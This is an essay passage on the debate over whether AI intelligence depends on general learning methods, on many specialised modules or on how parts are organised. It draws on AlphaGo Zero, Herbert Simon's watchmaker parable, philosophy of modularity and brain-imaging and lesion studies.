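Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, also doubts that clever design matters most, but he bases this on the history of AI. He thinks the main lesson of 70 years of research is that general methods which can use more computation beat methods that rely on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". The general methods he has in mind are search, which tries many possibilities, and learning.

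He describes the same pattern in several fields. Researchers build what they know about a subject into a program. This is satisfying and works at first, but then the program stops improving. Meanwhile computers get cheaper, and eventually someone overtakes it with a simpler method that uses far more computation. In chess, the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to capture how people understand the game. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built around knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. In vision, neural networks replaced programs that detected edges and particular shapes.

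Hanson and Sutton agree more than this suggests. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", which is almost exactly what Hanson argued in 2014. But unlike Hanson, he concludes that people should stop trying to put those contents into machines and should build only the methods that can find them. For Sutton, Cyc was the wrong project, even though its founder was right that a mind needs an enormous amount of knowledge.

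His lesson is also awkward for Yudkowsky, who paid much less attention to hardware. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes Yudkowsky's rough estimate that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a human. Progress in the following years depended on enormous increases in computation, and Hanson's predictions on this point were much better.

Sutton's history is persuasive, but it lists only successes. It leaves out the general methods that received more computation and still failed, so it can't show how often the approach works. The methods that succeeded also contain some built-in knowledge. Convolution, which he mentions as one of the few ideas left in computer vision, applies the same small filter at every position in an image, which assumes that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. The economist DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*,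 agrees that scaling keeps succeeding but asks for what range of problems this is true.

Scale and design cannot be fully separated, because extra computation helps only if someone has found a method that can use it. Sutton's argument is strongest against building knowledge of a particular subject into an AI, and gives weaker support to the claim that one general design is about as good as another.

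### What AlphaGo Zero dropped

The two sides soon had two Go programs from the AI company DeepMind to argue about. In Go, players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. In March 2016 AlphaGo, which had learned partly from the games of human experts, beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which was trained without any human games.

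*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, lists what else they removed. Earlier versions received human-designed descriptions of the position, but AlphaGo Zero received only the stones on the board and their recent history. Earlier versions used separate neural networks to suggest moves and to judge who was winning, while AlphaGo Zero used one network for both. It also no longer judged positions by playing quick games from them to the end.

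The network's parameters started at random, and the program improved them by playing against itself:

1. The network looks at a position, gives each possible move a probability and estimates the chance of winning.
2. A search program uses these guesses to look ahead. It prefers moves that have led to good positions so far, but adds a bonus for moves that it has rarely tried. The bonus is proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of times the search has tried it.
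3. After 1,600 of these trials, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program plays a move that the search has tried often. This is usually a better choice than the network's first guess.
4. When the game is over, training adjusts the network so that its probabilities are closer to the results of the search and its estimates are closer to the actual winner.
5. The improved network makes the search stronger, and the process repeats.

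The bonus keeps the search from settling too early on one move. A move with a probability of 0.4 that the search has already tried three times gets a bonus of 0.4/4 = 0.1, while an untried move with a probability of 0.2 gets 0.2. If both look equally good otherwise, the search picks the untried move next.

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was better than the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat that version by 100 games to 0. AlphaGo Zero used 4 of Google's specialised chips, while the older version used 48.

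### Yudkowsky's inference and Hanson's reply

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) called this evidence for his side. People had built up knowledge of Go over centuries, and DeepMind had discarded all of it and got a better player. He had understood Hanson to say that such accumulated knowledge would prevent AI from improving quickly in many fields at once. He also thought that, on Hanson's view, a single laboratory should not have been able to get so far ahead, because it would have needed components from many other companies. In about two years, programs had gone from never seriously threatening a professional to being far better than any human, without any AI redesigning itself. Yudkowsky wrote that he would have lost money betting against such speed.

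DeepMind's measurements support part of this view. Silver and colleagues trained four networks on the same set of games, so that only the designs differed. Replacing the old type of network with one borrowed from image recognition raised the program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, by more than 600 points. Combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. A player 600 points ahead should win about 97 games in 100, so the learner's architecture mattered a great deal in this program.

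The results are less clear about the effect of discarding human knowledge. Another DeepMind program, AlphaGo Master, had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the human-designed descriptions of the board. In DeepMind's tournament it scored 4,858 points, against 3,739 for the version that beat Lee and 5,185 for AlphaGo Zero. Master therefore achieved more than three quarters of the improvement while still using human knowledge. The comparison is rough because the programs also differed in other ways, but it suggests that discarding human knowledge contributed less than the new design and training.

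Hanson replied within days that computer scientists already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists and for fitting a line to data. He welcomed AlphaGo Zero as another. But all those tools together had not come close to producing human-level AI, and he saw no reason to think that this was the last one needed. He had never claimed that nobody would find another. When a reader objected that he was treating the result as no evidence at all, he answered that it had added one more tool to those the world already had.

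In his view, the best evidence would come from the complexity of systems that are good at a very broad range of tasks, and AlphaGo Zero was good only at Go. This is a fair reply to the claim that Go settled the debate. However, AlphaGo Zero had replaced a more complicated combination of tools that did the same job, which is a little more than adding another tool to a list. No sorting method had replaced such a combination for a skill that people found as difficult as Go.

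### What would change their minds

One reader who leaned towards Hanson said two findings would move them strongly towards Yudkowsky: confident agreement among scientists that the human brain is simple and uniform, and a long record of AI systems becoming more capable without becoming more complex. Hanson thought this was a reasonable account of the most relevant evidence. Another reader, who already expected any foom to be much smaller than Yudkowsky feared, proposed a test that bears more on foom than on architecture. They said it would be evidence against foom if researchers worked hard on networks that rewrite their own design and saw no large gains.

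Yudkowsky expected Hanson's supporters to fall back on the claim that the real world, unlike Go, is full of facts that an AI could not learn quickly. If they did, he suggested that they test this assumption by writing it down and watching for evidence against it.

Go is an easy case in several respects. Both players see the whole board, chance plays no part, and the rules determine who has won, so a computer can easily play millions of perfectly realistic practice games. Silver and colleagues list the knowledge they built in, including the exact rules, the shape of the board and the fact that a position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections. The technical analysis *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) points out that the program also benefited from the earlier success of networks designed for images, which suit a grid of stones very well. Self-play cannot teach subjects such as the history of China.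 People learn most of what they know about the world from other people, and one commenter on Yudkowsky's post expected the same to be true of any general AI.

The method did spread to other games almost at once. In December 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which, according to *Truth From Zero* (2017), could learn any two-player game of strategy if it had the rules and a lot of hardware. Weeks earlier, a commenter on Yudkowsky's post had doubted that the approach would suit chess, where fast search and simple rules for judging positions work well. AlphaZero then beat Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, while examining about a thousandth as many positions per second. The same commenter estimated that AlphaZero had about 5,000 times as much processing power and suggested that this alone might explain its lead. The estimate was crude, but it illustrates how easily extra computation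 can contribute to a new design's success.

Outside board games, human knowledge was harder to discard. DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, where players cannot see everything their opponents do, began by learning from human games. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* counts this as some evidence for Hanson, and notes that Google's paper on its language model PaLM 2 credits more people for work on the data than on the architecture.

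Language models fit the general-design view better in another way. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, used an ordinary transformer and beat many specialised programs at their own tasks. It was much better than GPT-2 mainly because it was bigger. Yudkowsky later cited GPT-3 as a sign that simple designs generalise even more widely than he had argued. But *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* finds no clear prediction of this in the original debate, and Yudkowsky had warned in his 2002 paper against expecting so much from a simple design.

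Whether GPT-3 meets the test that Hanson endorsed depends on whether one looks for complexity in its design or in its trained parameters. Its design was almost the same as GPT-2's, but it had more than 100 times as many parameters, and training had filled them with far more detail. The same question applies to AlphaGo Zero on a smaller scale. Its learning method can be described in five steps, but during training the program rediscovered many of the corner sequences that human experts use, then came to prefer new ones. AlphaGo Zero therefore showed that a general learner can produce its own knowledge of Go, not that a strong player can do without such knowledge.

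## The view that intelligence lies in how the parts are organised

A third view is that a mind's intelligence comes mainly from how well it brings the right skills together for each new problem, whether those skills came from evolution or training. Supporters agree with Hanson that a capable mind needs specialised parts. But they expect two minds with equally good parts to differ greatly in ability, depending on where the boundaries between the parts lie and how the parts pass results to each other. This claim is about how a finished system is organised, so it could be true whatever kind of learner produced the system.

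### Simon's watchmakers

Much of this thinking goes back to Herbert Simon, an economist and psychologist who helped to found AI research. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) asked why so many complicated things consist of parts within parts, as bodies consist of organs, organs of tissues and tissues of cells. He answered with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each and whose customers keep phoning. Whenever Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces and he has to start again. Hora builds stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. An interruption therefore undoes only the unit he is working on, so he prospers while Tempus loses his shop.

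Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance of an interruption each time either of them adds a part. The average number of steps needed to finish an assembly of *n* parts is then:

(0.99^−n − 1) / 0.01

For Tempus, *n* is 1,000, and the formula gives about 2.3 million steps per watch. For Hora, *n* is 10, and it gives about 10.6 steps per assembly. Hora needs 111 assemblies per watch (100 small units, 10 larger ones and the watch itself), or about 1,170 steps, so he is nearly 2,000 times as fast. Simon's rougher estimate was about 4,000 times, mainly because he compared the number of parts each man loses in an interruption, 100 for Tempus and 5 for Hora, although most of Hora's attempts reach the full ten parts.

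Both workshops use the same parts, so organisation accounts for the whole difference, which is far more than the factor of 100 at the top of Hanson's range. But the result depends heavily on how often the phone rings. If the chance of an interruption is 0.1 per cent, Tempus needs about 1,720 steps and Hora about 1,120, so Hora is only about 1.5 times as fast. If the phone never rings, Tempus is slightly faster, because he has no units to join together.

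The finished watches also keep time equally well. Simon's story is about how quickly a complicated thing can form. He applied it first to evolution, which he thought would produce complex forms much faster if there were stable intermediate forms. He did not take the exact numbers seriously. To reach a conclusion about intelligence, he also had to argue that solving a problem is like assembling a watch.

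His example was a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 50 billion billion attempts on average. If the lock is faulty and clicks whenever a dial reaches its correct setting, the burglar can set each dial separately and needs only about 500. Simon thought people solve hard problems in much the same way. A mathematician looking for a proof tries various steps, notices which ones seem to bring the goal closer and builds on those. Recognisable partial results serve the same purpose as Hora's stable units.

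The safe is also a counterexample to Cosmides and Tooby's claim that only built-in knowledge of a subject can narrow a search enough, because a burglar who knows nothing about locks can use the clicks to narrow the search.

### Systems that almost come apart

Few real problems divide as neatly as the faulty safe, because the right answer to one part often depends on the answers to other parts. Simon called a system "nearly decomposable" if the elements within each subsystem affect each other strongly but the subsystems affect one another only a little.

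He illustrated the idea with a building whose outer walls let no heat through. Thick walls separate the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room become about equally warm within hours, while the rooms take days to even out. Over a few hours, each room behaves almost independently of the others. Over several days, the other rooms affect a room only through their average temperatures, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

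A nearly decomposable mind would have similar advantages. The part that recognises faces could compare eyes and noses without involving the other parts, which would need only the result. Parnas's rule for dividing software serves much the same purpose by having each module hide its internal workings behind an interface.

Simon did not expect every system to fit perfectly. Consumer spending, for example, has strong links with most other parts of an economy, so he treated it as an exception. Minds may also have exceptions, such as the multiple-demand network, a set of brain areas that become active during many kinds of difficult task.

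Carruthers and others have used a version of Simon's argument to support massive modularity. They reason that evolution builds complicated things in small steps, so it must be able to change one part of the mind without upsetting the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two objections. The first is that some traits cannot change by themselves. The number of lungs, for instance, depends on the same processes that give the body its left-right symmetry. The second is that the way brains develop seems to prevent evolution from changing the size of one brain area without changing the others.

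Villena (2023), in *Massive Modularity*, makes the further objection that near-decomposability does not imply encapsulation. A part of the mind could be easy to separate from the rest and still draw on information from anywhere. Simon's argument therefore supports modules in the broad sense, but not in Fodor's. This suits the view that intelligence lies in organisation, since parts that could never use each other's information would be very hard to organise.

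### Fodor's argument that reasoning is not modular

Fodor (1985) thought that reasoning has no modular parts to organise. His explanation, in *Precis of The Modularity of Mind*, begins with reflexes. If a friend jabs a finger towards your eye, you blink even if you are certain that the friend would never hurt you, because the reflex has no access to that belief. Perception is more sophisticated than a reflex because it draws conclusions from incomplete evidence, but Fodor argued that it also has no access to most of what a person believes. He considered this an advantage because an animal that saw whatever it expected or hoped to see would not survive long.

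Deciding what to believe cannot be closed off in this way, for two reasons. First, any belief may turn out to bear on any other. In the nineteenth century, physicists' estimates of the sun's age counted against Darwin's theory because they seemed to leave too little time for evolution. A biologist who thought about living things with a module that had no access to facts about the sun would have missed this objection. Second, people judge an idea partly by its simplicity and its fit with their other beliefs, both of which depend on all their beliefs together. A module can use only its own store of information, so Fodor concluded that no module could decide what to believe.

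If Fodor was right that everything can affect everything else in higher thought, the view that intelligence lies in organisation faces as serious a problem as massive modularity does. He thought scientists could study modules because a module behaves in much the same way on its own as it does inside a mind. Higher thought would have no such parts, so nobody could explain it by describing how its parts fit together. Fodor considered higher thought deeply mysterious and expected it to remain so for a long time.

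### Competing modules and shared results

Dan Sperber and Carruthers both tried to explain flexible thinking with modules that have only limited information. In *Modularity and Relevance* (2005), Sperber proposed that an input activates every module it suits, but that these modules must then compete for the energy they need to finish their work. In his account, the mind can therefore concentrate on what matters at the moment without any part of it calculating what matters. In the summary of a 2004 talk, *How could a massively modular mind exhibit context-sensitivity?*, he compared this to the "invisible hand" of a market.

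Competition between modules could explain why a person stops reading when the room fills with smoke. It is less clear why competition would lead a biologist studying a fossil finch to think about the age of the sun, since the fossil would not obviously activate a module for physics. Sperber and Hugo Mercier suggested in 2018 that reason is one module among many, specialising in intuitions about reasons. Such a module could do one narrow job and still deal with any subject, because there can be reasons for believing almost anything.

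Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, questions the comparison between individual thinking and science. Scientists work together, write things down and take months or centuries to change their minds, whereas one person's thinking is private and often takes seconds. So an individual mind may not need to connect every idea with every other. This reduces Fodor's problem, but people clearly combine ideas from different subjects, and Carruthers accepts that a modular theory has to explain how.

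He thinks language combines the modules' outputs. Suppose one module produces the thought that a toy is in the corner with a long wall on the left, and another produces the thought that the toy is by the blue wall. The language system can express both as sentences and, because they mention the same toy and wall, merge them into a sentence about a corner with a long blue wall on the left. When the person silently says this sentence, the mind processes it like speech from outside, so every module can work on it and the cycle can start again.

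This explains how a mind could join two thoughts, but not why it would pick those two out of thousands. Carruthers adds a component that generates new sentences to consider, and proposes that the mind judges them by principles people already use to interpret what others tell them. The mind would then choose by trial and error, with a test at each stage, which is close to Simon's account of problem solving.

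Carruthers also argues that reasoning must use modules. A process that had to consult all of a person's beliefs would take far too long, he says, so each process must have access to only some of them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Samuels replies that a process can have access to all the beliefs without consulting them all. For example, people can find a number in a phone book without reading the whole book. The reply is correct, but a phone book is quick to use only because the names are in alphabetical order. Nobody has found an equally simple index of which beliefs are relevant to a new problem.

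A transformer learns something like such an index for its attention step, so a remark on the first page of a text can affect how the model interprets the last page. A modern computer can easily compare the roughly one million pairs of fragments in a text of 1,000 fragments. Fodor's pessimism about explaining such processes now looks excessive. But transformers are better evidence for a general design than for competing modules, because the same attention mechanism processes every subject.

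### Global workspace theory

The psychologist Bernard Baars set out his global workspace theory, which combines competition with sharing, in a 1988 book. It holds that many specialised systems work at the same time, mostly unconsciously, and compete to put their results into a shared workspace that has room for very little. The brain broadcasts the winning result to a wide range of other systems, any of which may respond. Baars wanted to explain consciousness, and as Carruthers describes the theory, a perception becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it. The theory is also a proposal for how specialised parts could cooperate without a manager that understands all their work.

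A workspace greatly reduces the number of connections that modules need. If each of 100 modules had its own line to each of the others, there would be 9,900 lines. With a workspace, each module needs only one line in and one line out, for a total of 200. But the modules have to take turns, so the workspace can become a bottleneck. A broadcast is also wasted on any module that cannot use the message.

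### An illustration with chains of modules

A hypothetical example illustrates how much organisation could matter. A mind with 100 modules might solve problems by running three of them in a row, each working on the output of the one before. If the same module can be used more than once, there are 100 × 100 × 100, or a million, possible procedures. Doubling the number of modules to 200 raises this to 8 million, while adding a fourth step with the original 100 modules raises it to 100 million.

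The calculation holds only if every module can use every other module's output. In practice, a module that identifies smells could not use information about a sentence's grammar. If only 10 of the 100 modules can use each output, the number of three-step chains falls to 100 × 10 × 10, or 10,000. A common format that let 20 modules use each output would increase this to 40,000 without adding any modules. Language could be such a format if Carruthers is right.

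It also assumes that the mind can find the useful chains among the useless ones. At one attempt per second, trying a million three-step chains takes more than 11 days, and trying 100 million four-step chains takes more than three years. Adding the fourth step therefore makes the search 100 times longer. If the mind could tell after each step whether it was right, as with the clicking safe, it would need at most 300 attempts to find a three-step chain and 400 to find a four-step one. So longer chains are most useful to a mind that can tell when it is making progress.

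Chains also pass on mistakes. If each module is right 90 per cent of the time and one error spoils the result, a three-step chain succeeds about 73 per cent of the time and a ten-step chain about 35 per cent. If each module is right 99 per cent of the time, the ten-step chain succeeds about 90 per cent of the time. Better organisation can therefore make Hanson's kind of improvement more valuable, because a mind that uses long chains needs very reliable modules.

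### What the view predicts

If intelligence lies in organisation, changing how a system's parts exchange results, without changing the parts themselves, should greatly change its ability across many kinds of task. Hanson expects only small differences among reasonable arrangements. Someone who believes in a powerful general learner would expect it to find a good arrangement for itself, so its starting arrangement should matter less as training continues.

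Organisation should also matter more for some tasks than for others. A person whose brain coordinated its parts badly might recognise faces and read familiar words well but struggle with an unfamiliar problem that requires several skills in turn. Among healthy people with similar individual skills, those whose brain areas exchange information more effectively should do better on a wide range of tests, so studies of brain connections and *g* are relevant.

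A third prediction is that adding modules without improving their coordination will bring smaller and smaller gains, and may eventually do harm. Early robots provide some evidence for this. From the mid-1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks built robots with no central controller, using simple modules that could block or overwrite each other's signals. Bryson reports that simple, independent modules tend to interfere with each other. Most later designers added a way to settle conflicts, such as a central planner or a vote among the modules, and Bryson's own modular AI systems used a separate module to order actions. Hanson could accept that a robot needs some coordination to work at all. The predictions differ on whether better coordination keeps bringing large gains beyond that minimum.

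They are hard to test because coordination can resemble either a specialised module or a general design, and it is supposed to differ from both. Minsky's manager that weighs height against width helps with only one kind of judgement, so Hanson could count it as one more module. A mechanism that coordinates every kind of thinking would look much more like a general design, especially if it also learned from experience, as Cannell thinks the basal ganglia do.

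## Specialised areas of the brain and whether their number tracks intelligence

Some regions of the human brain specialise in one kind of task, while others help with almost any difficult task, so people on every side of the dispute can find support for their view. It would help to know how specialised these regions are in adults, and whether species with a larger number of specialised regions are more intelligent.

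### What brain scans show

Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen levels, which change with the activity of nearby neurons. Marvi, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), in *An efficient multifunction fMRI localizer for high-level visual, auditory, and cognitive regions*, used it to look for 14 well-known regions in each of 20 adults. The participants watched short videos of faces, bodies, scenes, objects or strings of letters while listening to something unrelated, such as a story, a string of made-up words or an arithmetic problem. They answered a question about what they heard. Every type of video accompanied every type of sound equally often, so the researchers could separate their effects.

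Researchers located each region by comparing two conditions that differed mainly in whether they required the ability being studied. For thinking about other minds, they compared stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. In one story, Laura leaves for camp before she can braid her horse's mane, and William braids it while she is away. In another, a traffic camera photographs a black car that someone later paints red. Laura's belief and the photograph both become outdated, but only the first story requires the listener to think about what someone believes.

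| Region or network | Comparison | People in whom it appeared (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| Face area, right side | Faces against objects | 20 |
| Region for thinking about other minds, right side | False beliefs against outdated photographs | 17 |
| Language network, six regions on the left | English stories against made-up words | 18 to 20, depending on the region |
| Multiple-demand network, both sides | Arithmetic against English stories | 20 |

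The researchers located the regions using one part of the data and measured their responses in the rest, to avoid mistaking random noise for a preference. Most regions responded about twice as strongly to their preferred condition as to any other. This is good evidence of specialisation, but the regions do not have sharp edges. For each region, the researchers searched the patch of cortex where it usually lies and kept the tenth with the clearest preference. Across the whole patch, the preference was weak. They also looked for regions that other scientists had already discovered, so they cannot tell from their results how much of the cortex is specialised.

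The multiple-demand network responds to a task's difficulty rather than its subject. *Structure, function and connectivity fingerprints of the frontal eye field* describes how Fedorenko and colleagues tested this idea with easy and hard versions of very different tasks. These included arithmetic, remembering words or positions, and the Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that spells a different colour. The team analysed each person's brain separately. This matters because averaging many brains can make two neighbouring specialised regions look like one general region.

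An earlier, coarser scan raised a similar worry about the region for thinking about other minds by suggesting that it also redirects attention to unexpected events. Scholz, Triantafyllou and colleagues (2009), in *Distinct Regions of Right Temporo-Parietal Junction Are Selective for Theory of Mind*, scanned the area at higher resolution and found separate, neighbouring regions for the two functions.

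Closer study has not divided the multiple-demand network in the same way. Using data from 449 people, *A Domain-General Cognitive Core Defined in Multimodally Parcellated Human Cortex* (Assem, Glasser and colleagues, 2020) found a core of ten areas in each hemisphere that three kinds of mental task all activated. These areas lie far apart, mostly in the frontal and parietal lobes, but their activity rises and falls together even when people are resting. According to *Task and stimulus coding in the multiple-demand network*, another 17 areas show the same pattern more weakly. The whole network therefore has 27 of the 180 areas in each hemisphere, or 15 per cent. In a separate group of 15 people, *Organization of the human cerebral cortex estimated within individuals* found that a network in much the same place responded to heavier memory loads whether people were remembering faces, letters,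 words or scenes.

*The language network responds robustly to sentences across tasks* found that harder tasks raised activity in the multiple-demand network for both real sentences and meaningless words. The language network, by contrast, finds words and builds sentences, however hard that becomes, so the brain does not use one general processor for every difficult problem.

The multiple-demand network might coordinate specialised regions, as supporters of the organisation view would expect. It might instead hold information in memory or keep attention on the task. Any of these roles would make it more active during harder tasks, so scans alone cannot show which explanation is right.

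### What damage and stimulation show

Scans also cannot show that a person needs a region to do a task. A heat camera pointed at a moving car would show the exhaust pipe as well as the engine, but the car could move without its exhaust pipe.

Several people have lost the ability to recognise faces after brain damage but can still recognise other kinds of object. *The man who mistook his neuropsychologist for a popstar* points out that this does not prove that the brain has a separate system for faces. Faces all have the same basic features, so they may just be harder to tell apart than chairs and cups. Suppose a single recognition system needs 80 per cent of its capacity to recognise faces and 50 per cent to recognise objects. Damage that leaves it with 60 per cent would destroy face recognition but spare object recognition.

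Damage to such a system could not have the opposite effect, yet two people known as CK and AW can identify faces despite great difficulty with everyday objects. Together, the two kinds of case form a double dissociation, which is much stronger evidence for a separate system than either kind alone because it cannot be explained by one task being harder than the other. It does not show what the separate system does. The psychologist Martha Farah proposed that people recognise most objects by their parts, such as a chair's legs and seat, but rely on a different form of processing for faces. If so, the system may be specialised for a way of seeing that happens to suit faces, rather than for faces themselves.

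Faces and printed words provide another double dissociation, since some patients have trouble only with faces and others only with reading. Sceptics suspected that earlier tests were too easy to reveal milder problems with the supposedly intact ability. Robotham and Starrfelt (2017) addressed this objection in *Face and Word Recognition Can Be Selectively Affected by Brain Injury* and concluded that selective cases exist.

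People who have had trouble with faces all their lives are a more mixed group. *Progress in perceptual research* describes a review of 238 such cases, in which most people also had some trouble with objects. Gerlach and Starrfelt found problems with both faces and objects in an early study of ten people, but when they repeated the experiments with 21 new people in *Evidence for a Classical Dissociation between Face and Object Recognition* (2024), object recognition was in the normal range. The minority who have trouble only with faces are more informative than the majority, because whatever disturbs one brain region may easily disturb its neighbours too. A few well-tested cases of people with problems in only one ability are enough to show that it can be impaired without the other.

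Some researchers think the face area is specialised for visual expertise of any kind, rather than for faces in particular. *Is increased activation in the fusiform face area to Greebles* describes their view that faces activate the area because almost everyone has practised recognising them since birth. To test this, experimenters train people to tell apart invented objects called Greebles and look for more activity in the face area. Greebles look somewhat like faces, however, which complicates the test. If the expertise view is correct, the face area is a good example of a not-fully-general module, since it would also help birdwatchers recognise birds and car enthusiasts recognise cars.

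The classic evidence for specialised language areas comes from two regions on the left side of the brain. *Neuroscience basics for LessWrongians*, a reply to some of Yudkowsky's remarks in the 2011 debate, gives the textbook account. Damage to Broca's area makes it hard to produce words and sentences, though patients seem to understand speech. Damage to Wernicke's area leaves people able to speak in fluent, grammatical sentences that make little sense. According to the post, people are unaware of the work these regions do, so a task that feels effortless may still depend on specialised machinery. Introspection is therefore an unreliable way to judge how many modules a mind needs.

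Brain damage also provides some evidence about general problem solving. *Graph lesion-deficit mapping of fluid intelligence* compared 227 patients, each with damage on one side of the brain, with 165 healthy people. Both groups took Raven's Advanced Progressive Matrices, which involves working out which shape completes a pattern. Only the patients with damage to the frontal lobes did worse than healthy people, and damage on the right had a larger effect. This fits well with the idea that the frontal part of the multiple-demand network is important for problem solving. It is harder to reconcile with the idea that the parietal part is equally important, or with any theory in which problem solving depends evenly on the whole cortex.

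Electrical stimulation is more precise than injury because surgeons can switch it on and off. Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020), in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, studied eight epilepsy patients who already had electrodes on the surface of their brains. Many of the sites under the electrodes responded most strongly to faces, but stimulation distorted how patients saw faces only at a site towards the back of the fusiform gyrus. A strong response to faces is therefore a poor guide to how much a region contributes to seeing them.

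Even so, stimulating one brain region can affect distant ones. *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* describes a patient in whom researchers stimulated four face-selective regions. Each time, distant face regions also became less selective, including some in the other hemisphere. When stimulation distorts how a face looks, the cause may be a disturbance to the whole network rather than to one site.

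### The case against strict modules

Researchers who favour distributed coding think that the brain represents a face through a pattern of activity across many regions, most of which respond no more to faces than to other things. Brain scans had shown that such patterns contain information about faces. Schrouff and colleagues tested how much this information matters. Of their 357 electrode sites, 190 responded to at least one kind of picture, and 48 responded more to human faces than to anything that was not a face. They trained a program to tell from the electrical activity whether a patient was looking at a human face. With all the sites, it succeeded for all eight patients. Without the 48 face sites, it did better than chance for only two. Using only the face sites reduced its accuracy by about 5 per cent on average.

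This favours the specialised sites, but the researchers chose and tested the face sites with the same data, which tends to make the chosen sites look better than they are. Marvi and colleagues chose sites with one part of their data and tested them with another, but the patients here had seen too few pictures for that.

Thinking about minds seems to involve more of the brain than seeing faces does. *Electrocorticographic evidence of a common neurocognitive sequence for mentalizing*, another study with implanted electrodes, found active sites in nearly all parts of the cortex when people thought about themselves or others, but 55 per cent of sites did not respond.

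In the largest test of distributed processing so far, the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration of neuroscience groups in Europe and the United States, trained 139 mice to move a striped patch from one side of a screen to the middle by turning a wheel with their front paws. A mouse received a drop of water if it succeeded and heard a burst of noise if it failed. *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour* (Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues, 2025) reports recordings from 279 brain areas. The recordings picked up 621,733 units, some of which were groups of neurons, and 75,708 of them met the standard for well-isolated single neurons.

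The brain represented some parts of the task much more widely than others. About 0.5 per cent of neurons tracked which side the patch was on, while 4 per cent tracked which way the mouse was about to turn the wheel. The researchers could estimate the speed of the wheel from activity in 163 of the 201 areas they analysed, and could tell from nearly every area whether the mouse had just received water. Information about the patch appeared in the visual part of the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, after about 34 milliseconds and in the main visual area of the cortex after about 42. It reached parts of the midbrain and hindbrain, where activity also reflected the mouse's choice, after 100 to 120 milliseconds.

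Recordings show where information is present but not where the animal needs it, so Meshulam and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that the results rule out a model in which only a few brain systems produce a given behaviour. Signals about movement may reach many areas simply to indicate that the body is moving, and much of the response to water probably came from licking. In earlier experiments that the paper cites, researchers silenced regions that appeared to take part in a decision, sometimes with little effect on behaviour. The mouse recordings are much stronger evidence against sealed-off modules, since an area that constantly receives signals about movement and rewards is hardly isolated from the rest of the brain.

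Mouse brains may also be less divided than human ones. *Principles of Network Architecture Emerging from Comparisons of the Cerebral Cortex* (Finlay, 2016) compares the wiring of mice and macaques. Fibres in the mouse cortex can extend about 10 millimetres, far enough to connect any two points. In macaques they can extend about 50 millimetres, only around half the distance needed. Connections in the larger brain are therefore more local, although groups of highly connected areas in the frontal and parietal lobes still link its parts. Larger brains are more modular in the network sense, at least partly because long fibres take up so much room.

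None of this is a problem for Hanson's view, because his modules need not sit in one place. A company's payroll system is a module even if it runs on computers in ten buildings. But if modules can be spread out and share tissue, we can't count them by counting areas on a map of the brain.

### Whether more intelligent species have more areas

Cortical areas are the only candidates for modules that anyone has counted across many species. According to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* (Mahon, 2024), small-brained mammals have about 10 to 15, mostly for sensing and moving, while humans may have close to 200. Most of the additional areas lie between the sensory and motor regions, in association cortex, which combines different kinds of information. The number of areas and intelligence both rise a great deal from shrews to humans, but so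 do brain size and the number of neurons, which makes it hard to tell what is responsible for the greater intelligence.

Comparing monkeys and humans gives less support to the idea that areas matter most. Changeux, Goulas and Hilgetag (2020), in *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain*, put the surface of the cortex at about 105 square centimetres per hemisphere in macaques and 973 in humans, more than nine times as much. But a recent macaque map has 129 areas and a human one just over 180 per hemisphere, only about 1.4 times as many. The average human area is therefore between six and seven times as large as the average macaque area, so evolution seems to have increased the size of areas much more than their number.

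These counts depend heavily on the method. Some maps rely on how cells look under a microscope, while others also use connections, responses to tasks or the way an area represents the visual field. In the 2011 debate, Yudkowsky argued that the brain's design could not be very complicated because each side of the cortex has only "52 major areas". His figure matches Korbinian Brodmann's numbering from the early twentieth century, which was based on cell structure. The newer human map has about 3.5 times as many areas for the same cortex, a much larger difference than that between the human and macaque counts.

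The mouse shows the same problem on a smaller scale. Laramée and Boire (2015), in *Visual cortical areas of the mouse*, describe a map based on cell structure that has only two areas beside the main visual area. Later studies of connections and responses found at least nine. Maps of the squirrel show a simpler arrangement than the newer maps of the mouse, although squirrels are active by day and rely more on sight. Laramée and Boire think researchers need to examine the squirrel again before drawing conclusions. The count also depends on how researchers group areas. Herculano-Houzel, Watson and Paxinos (2013), in *Distribution of neurons in functional areas of the mouse cerebral cortex*, divided the mouse cortex into 18 areas by combining about 50 smaller ones from a standard atlas.

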